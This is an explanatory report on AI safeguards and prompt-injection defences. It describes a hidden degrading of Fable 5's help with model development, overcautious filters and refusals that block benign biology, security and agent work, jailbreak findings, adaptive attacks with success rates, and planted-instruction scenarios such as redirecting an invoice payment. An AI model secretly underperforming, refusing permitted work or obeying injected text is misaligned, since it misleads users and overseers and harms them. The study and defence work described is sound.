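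Outsiders also have trouble judging such claims from screenshots, because somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows one way to do this more consistently. The researchers attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. They used the same five judge models for all three targets and counted an apparent success only if at least four judges agreed. The judges can still all make the same mistake, but the developer does not decide which answers count as harmful.

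Amazon researchers made the other disputed finding, which led to the government order that took Fable 5 offline for most of June. They found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It therefore classed the finding as minor.

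This is a good argument that attackers gained little, but it is less reassuring about the filters, which let through something Anthropic had set them to block. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale that starts from the same comparison with existing tools, so it would presumably give Amazon's finding a low score too. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic is a party to the dispute and wrote the scale's first draft, so other companies and governments have good reason to check it.

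Anthropic considered the reported technique a minor problem, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a limit on helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic made the model less effective at this work, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Unlike the other filters, this limit gave users no notice and no fallback. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

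The research company SemiAnalysis and others called the restriction "secret sabotage". The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company undid the restriction within 48 hours.

Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid speeding up the companies most willing to break those terms. Rule-breakers are also less likely to work around a limit they can't see. But without a notice, an engineer may build on a worse answer instead of using another model or complaining that the limit was applied by mistake. Scientists who study the model's abilities could also unknowingly publish wrong results. The objection to hiding the limit holds even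 if it affected as little traffic as Anthropic estimated, because nobody could tell whether they were affected.

### How Anthropic loosened the filters

The biology filters were the broadest at launch, when Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, detailed the harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to another model fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

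In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the cyber filters would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code. The company described this as a reduction in false positives, but part of it came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. A filter can therefore produce fewer false positives either because it has become more accurate or because the developer permits more.

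Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests than before in early tests. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The safeguards still send many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, companies that build products on the model have to set up this fallback themselves.

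These reductions suggest that Fable 5's first filters were much stricter than necessary, as Anthropic more or less said at the time. The company chose to release a broad filter early and narrow it later, and estimated that waiting for a precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This was probably a good tradeoff for most users, but biologists bore much of the burden.

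### Researchers who need the blocked answers

Security professionals do many of the same things as criminals. A penetration tester, hired to break into a client's systems, looks for a way in, gains higher privileges and moves from one machine to another. Anthropic classes penetration testing and bug bounties as high-risk dual use, which it intended Fable 5 to block until the company had better ways to limit access to trusted people. It acknowledges that only the person's identity and authorisation separate this work from crime. A classifier usually cannot verify either from the text of a request, because anyone can claim to have permission.

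Anthropic says its safety margin also blocks a large fraction of low-risk defensive requests, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. Even log analysis and debugging, which the company means to allow, can trigger the filters by mistake.

In biology, the same work can also serve harmful or beneficial ends. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who grow a dangerous virus may be making a weapon or a vaccine. Anthropic admitted in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, although the company considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

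The filters also make models harder to compare. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and still set a record score of 53%. Its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured it separately from its fallback. Anthropic's own results give an idea of how much the filters lower scores on ordinary technical work. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%.

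Falling back to another model can also weaken a different protection, as it did when Opus 4.8 proved worse at resisting prompt injection.

### Vetted access, and who grants it

In response, Anthropic lets some of these researchers use the less restricted Mythos models after checking who they are. This addresses the main difficulty because verification can include checks on an applicant's employer and purpose, which a classifier cannot make. Anthropic can also keep strict filters for everyone else.

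Access has spread slowly. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of partners who defend important software and infrastructure. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and R&D World describes the life sciences programme as invitation-only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both security teams and life scientists could apply by November, and security teams could also ask for fewer restrictions on cheaper models. By then, biologists had gone months without the strongest model for their work.

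One objection is that such programmes favour people with institutions behind them. A large security company can document its identity and contracts. A student, or an independent researcher who finds flaws for bounties, may be just as honest but have much less documentation. Restricting access by country is even harsher, since a hospital in Kenya faces some of the same criminals as one in Ohio and has no say in an agreement between Anthropic and the US government.

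Anthropic also has a conflict of interest in deciding who gets access, even if it judges every application fairly. It sells Claude Security, a product that searches code for vulnerabilities and runs on Mythos 5.2, so other security companies may have to ask a competitor for access to the model its own product uses.

Vetting can also fail. A dishonest employee of an approved organisation has the same access as honest colleagues, and a stolen account may be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, so approved users still give up some privacy in return for fewer blocked requests.

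Someone has to make these decisions as long as the models are too dangerous to offer without filters but too useful to withhold from defenders. A developer knows its model best and can act quickly, which is a reason to involve it but not to leave it in sole charge. Anthropic itself wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. Publishing the criteria, explaining each rejection and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would answer much of the complaint about fairness, and would not require giving the model to anyone who can't safely have it.

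## Can training make a model resist injected instructions?

A model can resist a jailbreak by declining the user's request. Resisting indirect prompt injection is harder, because the request is legitimate and the agent needs the email or web page that contains the attack. The agent has to ignore the attacker's instruction and still use the rest of the text. By late 2026, researchers had trained openly available models that limited strong attackers to about one success in ten attempts. An earlier trained defence failed nine times in ten in the same tests. The training does not guarantee resistance, and it made some of the models worse at ordinary tasks.

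### Ranking and marking instructions

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that a model may receive safety policies, a developer's guidance, a user's requests and information found online all at once. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources by trust, and training teaches the model to obey the more trusted source when two conflict. The model should then follow the user's request over a conflicting instruction on a web page.

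The model can apply the ranking only if it can tell where each piece of text came from. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text and relies on the system prompt to explain the marks. A sturdier method gives untrusted text its own message type, alongside the types for the developer and the user. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that well-written software can stop text inside such a message from changing its type. An attacker can still imitate a trusted message inside it, and the model may treat the imitation as real. The software guarantees the label, but the model must be trained to respect it, whereas a database always treats the values in a parameterised query as data.

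Training models to follow the instruction hierarchy has not been enough to stop a determined attacker. OpenAI gave its downloadable model GPT-OSS-20B this training, yet *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attacker succeeded against it 97% of the time.

### Learning from attacked examples

SecAlign, a defence from 2025, teaches the distinction by comparing answers. Its developers take an ordinary exercise, such as a question and a passage to answer it from, and insert an instruction from another exercise into the passage. The original model produces the good answer by responding to the untouched exercise and the bad answer by responding to the inserted instruction, so nobody has to write either by hand. Training then uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the good answer more likely than the bad one when the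 model reads the altered passage.

The later version, Meta-SecAlign, looked close to a solution when tested against a fixed list of planted instructions. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter those instructions while handling banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested Meta-SecAlign and 11 other defences against adaptive attackers. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to break it, choosing from automated search, reinforcement learning, mathematical optimisation and human testers.

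| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design |

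RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other defences target prompt injection. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these figures because they tested each defence with its own procedure.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They had ample computing power, and their automated search received a detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a criminal usually can't get. But more than 500 people with much less information entered an online competition and together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

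Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defences more than half the time. The later study, by Nasr and colleagues, covered more kinds of defence and had higher success rates. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, so developers could hardly dismiss it as the work of outsiders. The study also changed what counts as evidence that a defence works. No test can prove a defence secure, so the best evidence its designers can offer is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. Reporting results only for a fixed list of attacks does not meet that standard.

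Such testing has since become cheap. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the study's search attack with cheaper models and can run it on 80 AgentDojo cases, making 800 attempts per case, for under $200.

### SecPO

Chen and colleagues, who also developed SecAlign, blame its failure on two things: weak training attacks and a flaw in the training aim.

DPO limits how far a model may drift from the original, so that it keeps its abilities. It measures the drift on the attacked passages, where the original model tends to obey the attacker. The training therefore pulls the model away from the bad behaviour and also holds it near that behaviour. SecPO, published in October 2026, changes the point of comparison. The trained model should respond to an attacked text as the original model would have responded to the same text without the attack. In symbols, training minimises

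loss = −log σ( β log [π(g | a) / π₀(g | c)] − β log [π(b | a) / π₀(b | c)] )

Here π(g | a) is the probability that the model in training gives the good answer g to the attacked text a. The bad answer is b, the clean text is c, and the original model is π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison with the original model constrains training. DPO uses the same formula with a in place of c.

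DPO and SecPO can give the same training example very different weights. Suppose the original model favours the good answer by 30 units of log-probability on the clean text, but favours the bad answer by 30 when the attack is added. Partway through training, the new model finds the two answers equally likely on the attacked text. With β at 0.1, DPO gives this example about 5% of its maximum weight, because the model has moved far from the original's behaviour on the attacked text. SecPO gives it about 95%, because the model is still far from behaving as if the attack were absent.

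To get stronger training attacks, the researchers had one model write injections and another score them. They made 240 attempts per exercise against the current version of the model being trained, then trained it on the most effective ones. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They then reused the injections to train a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

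The table gives results for the larger model. SEP is a benchmark of short tasks with an instruction planted in the material, and DTaP covers longer agent tasks in 12 settings. In the first four rows, an attack counts as successful if any of the allowed attempts works.

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign method | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
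| SEP, tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Across the three adaptive attacks on SEP, the highest success rate was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On the smaller Llama model, the highest rates were 12.3% and 95.1%. SecPO's training used none of these three attacks, so the model learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Against genetic search on Qwen, better training attacks alone lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new aim lowered it to 13.3%.

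The AgentDojo result comes from 80 cases, and the attacker succeeded in seven. The average cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That would deter an attacker who sends the same message to thousands of strangers, but not one targeting a single company's bank account.

Many of the attacks that still work present the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might notice nothing. Chen and colleagues think their result weakens the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but they do not consider prompt injection solved. They turned off Qwen's written reasoning throughout, and they assume the agent always knows which text is untrusted.

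### Changing what the model attends to

Heads of Security, also from October 2026, adds a small control to the model's attention without changing the original weights. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head calculates how much the current token should draw on every earlier one. Some heads help the model follow instructions, while others do jobs such as copying text.

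The surrounding software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the message format. Each attention head has a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each pairing of labels. The gate multiplies the head's attention before the model rescales the total to 100%. If a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can summarise it.

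This required training only 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign on the same model. Shilov and colleagues then trained attackers by reinforcement learning and tried them on InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents that read planted instructions. The most successful attacker had these rates:

| Model | Original | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
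| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

These low rates may partly reflect how the attackers learned. An attacker trained against Heads of Security on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from, and attackers trained on SecAlign did better. An attacker given the model's weights reached a 50% success rate, but it needed roughly three times as much computing power as it did against the other versions. The defense therefore slows such an attacker but doesn't stop it, which matters most for models that anyone can download.

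The gates also made the model worse at reporting attacks. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and point out injected instructions, the original model flagged 11% of the injections and the protected one flagged 3%. After training, a minority of gates increased attention to untrusted text, and with only those switched on, the model flagged 28%. An operator who wants to know about attacks might therefore prefer a different setting or a separate detector.

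### Attackers that help with training

Commercial developers also train on attacks, and have the resources to continue after release. OpenAI described its cycle in December 2025, after its automated attacker had found the resignation email. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacker revises the injection using the record of the run. It can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work, then runs the attacker against those versions. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can add attacks seen in real use to the cycle.

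In July 2026, OpenAI described a successor called GPT-Red. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), the company trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which systems improve by competing with each other. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red and that it had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6's results on Gray Swan's benchmark that month showed that the training had not made it immune.

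Finding more attacks does not necessarily produce a better defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training material for the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against kinds of attack that neither had seen. The highest success rate for these new attacks was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's collection and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

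The researchers attribute this to PISmith having mostly repeated the same few tricks. Rewarding an attacker for every success does little to move it away from a method that works. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so an attacker can score well by rephrasing the same trick. To check this, the researchers sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each tool's collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both tools, the score stopped improving early in training.

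The explanation is better supported than the effect. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model. So training on the larger collection still made the model safer than no training, but less safe than training on the smaller one. The larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons, but the results in each of the three differed by only one or two tasks.

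PIPETTE, He et al.'s own system, gives the attacker an extra reward when a working attack uses a new strategy. After this training, adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. This supports the idea that variety in the attacks matters, although PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from them.

Another approach is to explain the agent's mistakes to it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserts attacks into recordings of successful tasks and lets the agent choose what to do next. A stronger model then explains why the hijacked choices are worse than the right one, and the agent is trained on that explanation together with the right action. An adaptive attacker's success rate on InjecAgent ended below 20% against this method, compared with more than 60% against Meta-SecAlign.

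### What the trained models lose

Ordinary training on attacks can teach an agent to stop working whenever a text looks suspicious, since that is the simplest way to avoid obeying a planted instruction. In experiments by He and colleagues, training the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy correct actions lowered its success rate on AgentDojo tasks with no attack present from 40% to about 16%. Training it with reinforcement learning instead lowered this to between 26% and 30%. Qwen3-4B lost much less, and with PIPETTE its success rate rose slightly, from 62% to 65%.

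Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss in performance from SecPO on nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks. Qwen averaged 88.9% on the six non-agent benchmarks before training and 89.1% after. Its score on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plan based on what it reads, stayed at 71.7%.

The same benchmarks also showed hardly any loss from the Meta-SecAlign method, with an average of 88.4%. Yet Shilov and colleagues found severe damage in the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model when they changed the format of the questions, so a good average on standard tests may miss this kind of fault. Their figures for Llama-3.3-70B with no attack present are below, where a worked example is a sample question and answer placed before the real question.

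| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), no worked examples | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, one worked example | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), five worked examples | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions), five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| AgentDojo | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
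| WASP (web tasks) | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |

Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the worked examples instead of the real question. In conversations, it sometimes continued with an earlier request after the user had moved on. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from its training exercises, which each contain a single request, and that more varied exercises might prevent this.

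Heads of Security preserved usefulness on the question-answering tests and on AgentDojo, and lost about four points on WASP. On AgentDyn, however, it lost almost half of the original model's successes. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an agent to adapt as it goes, and the claim of preserved usefulness is therefore much weaker for agents than for question answering.

Commercial models can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues measured scores of 70.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 83.3% for GPT-5.5 on AgentDyn, and they attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals. If a developer reported only attack success rates, those refusals would count in the model's favor.

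### When ignoring the text is the mistake

A model that finishes its task may still have left something out. Suppose a user asks a model to translate a product manual. The manual is full of instructions, and the model should translate them all without obeying any. If it skips a suspicious sentence, it passes a security test because it did not follow the sentence, but the user gets an incomplete manual.

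*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes whether a model obeys injected text, treats it as data, or ignores it. In one kind of task, the model must list every university mentioned in a document. The document contains a planted question about a university not mentioned elsewhere. If the model answers the question, the injection worked. If it adds that university to the list, it treated the question as data. If it does neither, it ignored the question. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore it.

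Across 1,168 examples, none of the 48 combinations of model, defence and setting scored high on both security and fidelity. The original Llama-3.3-70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. With SecAlign, the 8-billion-parameter Llama also reached 99.3% security, with 73.9% fidelity. These tests used fixed attacks, so the security figures are probably too high.

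Defences with similar attack success rates can differ considerably in how often they make a model ignore planted text instead of treating it as data. Among the examples where the small Llama had originally obeyed the planted text, SecAlign made it treat the text as data in 54% of cases and ignore it in 37%. With another defence, DefensiveTokens, the model treated the text as data in 27% and ignored it in 60%. Both defences had attack success rates close to zero, so those rates would not help an operator choose between them for a translation service.

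More training can recover some of the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the small SecAlign model further, to prefer treating planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which this training left out, the model then ignored the planted text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and obeyed it in fewer than 1%.

SecPO may well have the same weakness, although Hermon and colleagues' study came out before it. SecPO's stated aim is to produce the answer the original model would have given without the planted text. That is ideal for a summary, but it means a translation would leave out the planted sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they train the model to ignore injected content, and that processing it as data is a separate goal.

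How much fidelity a system should give up depends on its job. Hermon and colleagues calculate that a system should drop a suspicious passage rather than keep it when the probability that it is an attack exceeds F / (F + S), where F is the harm from losing a benign passage and S is the harm from a hijack. If a hijack does 99 times as much harm, as it might for an agent that makes payments, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If losing a passage does as much harm as a hijack, the threshold is 50%, so a model trained to one fixed level of suspicion cannot suit both jobs.

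No threshold helps when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a software manual. Shilov and colleagues say their gates can't handle this case, and Chen and colleagues say that getting a model to reliably follow such instructions only when they fit the user's request is an open problem. An operator can label the manual as trusted, but then the model has no protection if an attacker has edited it.

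## What can strict limits outside the model guarantee, and at what cost?

Training leaves the response to a suspicious instruction up to the model, while a hard limit takes some decisions out of its control. The best designs can guarantee that text an agent reads never adds an action to its task, but not that the text is true.

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an assistant, "Pay the invoice that Ashdown Paper emailed today." The assistant has to find the email, read the amount ($480) and the account number, and make the payment. An attacker could plant an instruction in another email telling the assistant to send $5,000 to a stranger. Or an attacker could change the account number on the invoice itself, so that the assistant might do exactly what the owner asked and still pay a thief. Strict limits are much better at stopping the first attack than the second.

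### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under least privilege, the assistant gets a key that can read email but not send or delete it, and a payment tool that can pay up to $1,000 a day to accounts on a list of approved suppliers. The payment software enforces both limits. An attacker with complete control of the model still can't pay an account that isn't on the list or spend more than $1,000 in a day. This guarantee assumes that the software works, that the list is correct, and that the assistant can neither edit the list nor reach the bank some other way.

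The same limit stops the owner from paying a new supplier until someone adds the account. It still lets a hijacked or confused assistant pay Ashdown twice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised. The payment key therefore works equally well for an invoice nobody mentioned.

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections the agent can reach. If the assistant opens Ashdown's attachment in a sandbox with no network access, malicious code in the attachment can't send the firm's files anywhere, unless the sandbox has the kind of flaw that Claude Mythos 5.1 found in another sandbox. But the payment has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and the sandbox can't check whether it is the right payment.

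### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers decide which access to remove. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

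Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but widened the third to include any change the agent can make, so the rule covers payments as well as leaks.

Paying the invoice involves all three properties. The email comes from outside, the bank account is sensitive, and a payment changes something. The owner could have the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, which removes the first property as long as nobody has broken into Ashdown's mailbox. Or the assistant could prepare the payment and leave the owner to approve it. Taking away access to the bank account would also satisfy the rule, but then the assistant couldn't pay the invoice.

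An agent's access may also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then gains access to internal systems after the software has permanently cut off its outside communication. The order matters because an attack has to get from the hostile text to the private data and then out again.

Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", but this is true only where software prevents the agent from having the property it is supposed to lack. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a request, and that the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background tasks where stopping to ask a person would defeat the purpose.

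### Planning before reading

Another approach keeps all three properties but fixes the assistant's actions in advance. The assistant writes a plan from the owner's request alone: find today's email from Ashdown, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. Software then carries out those steps and no others. An instruction in an email to forward the inbox has no effect, because the plan has no forwarding step and the assistant finished it before reading the email.

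The guarantee covers which actions the system takes and in what order, but not their details, so hostile text can still supply the account number for the planned payment.

The plan also has to stay out of reach of untrusted text while the agent works. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models for this. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them under labels. The privileged model can request the account number in item 1, receive the answer as item 2, and order a payment to item 2 without being given the contents of either item.

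An attack in the invoice can hijack only the quarantined model, which can return a false answer but cannot pay anyone. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller has checked that it belongs to a fixed set, such as yes or no. A later collection of design patterns that Willison describes uses the same idea to sort files. A separate agent reads each file and may report only whether it is relevant.

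Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. It also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it fails if the user pastes a stranger's message into the request.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, also protects the details of an action. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw that CaMeL's developers had found in Willison's earlier design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the address from the notes. If an attacker has edited them, the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed. The account number on the invoice has the same weakness.

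In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records how each value depends on earlier ones. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, each value's record includes where the value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter passes the call and these records to a rule written in code, which allows or denies the call.

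The interpreter would record that the account number came from an email. A sensible rule would allow the payment only if the number matches one on the supplier list, and would otherwise require the owner's approval. But the interpreter would just as strictly enforce a careless rule, such as one that allows any payment under $500.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts: the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and the software enforces the chosen rules on every tool call. Text the agent reads can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows but can't add a new one. If the plan includes adding a late fee when the invoice is overdue, a false date can trigger the fee but not a transfer that isn't in the plan.

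The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Suppose one agent reads the invoice and then asks a second agent, in an ordinary sentence, to make the payment. The second agent treats that sentence as its user's request, including any hostile text copied into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it on each agent, which is rare but still breaks the guarantee. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel.

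### Labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, uses an older method from computer security. Every piece of data has a label for who may read it and a label for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter of each. For data x and y with permitted readers R(x) and R(y), the readers of the combination are

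R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If the owner and the bookkeeper may read the bank balance, and the owner and Ashdown may read the order, then only the owner may read a message that draws on both. Similarly, a result counts as untrusted if any part of it came from an untrusted source.

Costa and colleagues then apply two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its details come from trusted data. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can enforce one rule alone or require both. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies similar labels to an agent's command line, notes that a system may also accept any action that passes at least one of the rules. Private data can then go to someone who is not on its list of permitted readers, but only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

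For an ordinary agent, the first rule is very restrictive. Once the assistant reads Ashdown's email, everything in its context counts as untrusted, so it cannot pay anyone for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values behind labels, as Willison's controller does, but it hides them only when showing them would lower the trust level of the context. The rules can also treat parts of an action differently, for example by letting the message attached to a payment contain untrusted text but requiring the account number to come from the owner or the supplier list.

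FIDES also labels data by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction. For example, the assistant could use a quarantined model to check whether today's mail includes an invoice from Ashdown and, if the answer is yes, pay a fixed monthly sum to the account on file. An attacker who controls the answer can trigger or prevent that payment, but can't redirect it.

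The confidentiality guarantee covers only the direct movement of data. Someone who can watch which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the data from the pattern. Costa and colleagues also leave out the timing and size of network messages, which revealed conversation topics in the Whisper Leak study. They decided against a stricter guarantee because it would have ruled out almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read something private.

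In a test of FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 attacks succeeded without protection and none succeeded with the rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers checked them by hand and did not count them as real injections. The zero result therefore means that no attack broke the rules as the researchers had written them.

When nobody attacked it, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across AgentDojo's four settings. Applying the rules cut this to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, mostly because the rules worked as intended. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and then pay someone or change account details according to what it says. The owner wants to pay Ashdown the same way. The tested version left out the fixed-answer feature, which might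 have allowed the agent to complete a few more of these tasks.

### CapLite

Some protections depend on a model to write the agent's plan or the rules it must follow. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that small models do this badly. It tested 15 openly available models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Mistakes in the rules for what the agent was allowed to do let attacks through, while mistakes in the plan for what it would do, as in CaMeL, mostly made the task fail. In 68% of cases, one model failed to produce a program that CaMeL could run.

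CapLite, which the researchers published in November, takes these decisions away from the model. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planner commits to every action that will change something. Fixed code then checks that each recipient, amount, object and destination exactly matches a value in the user's request. If a value appears only in the material the agent reads, the software asks the user to confirm it.

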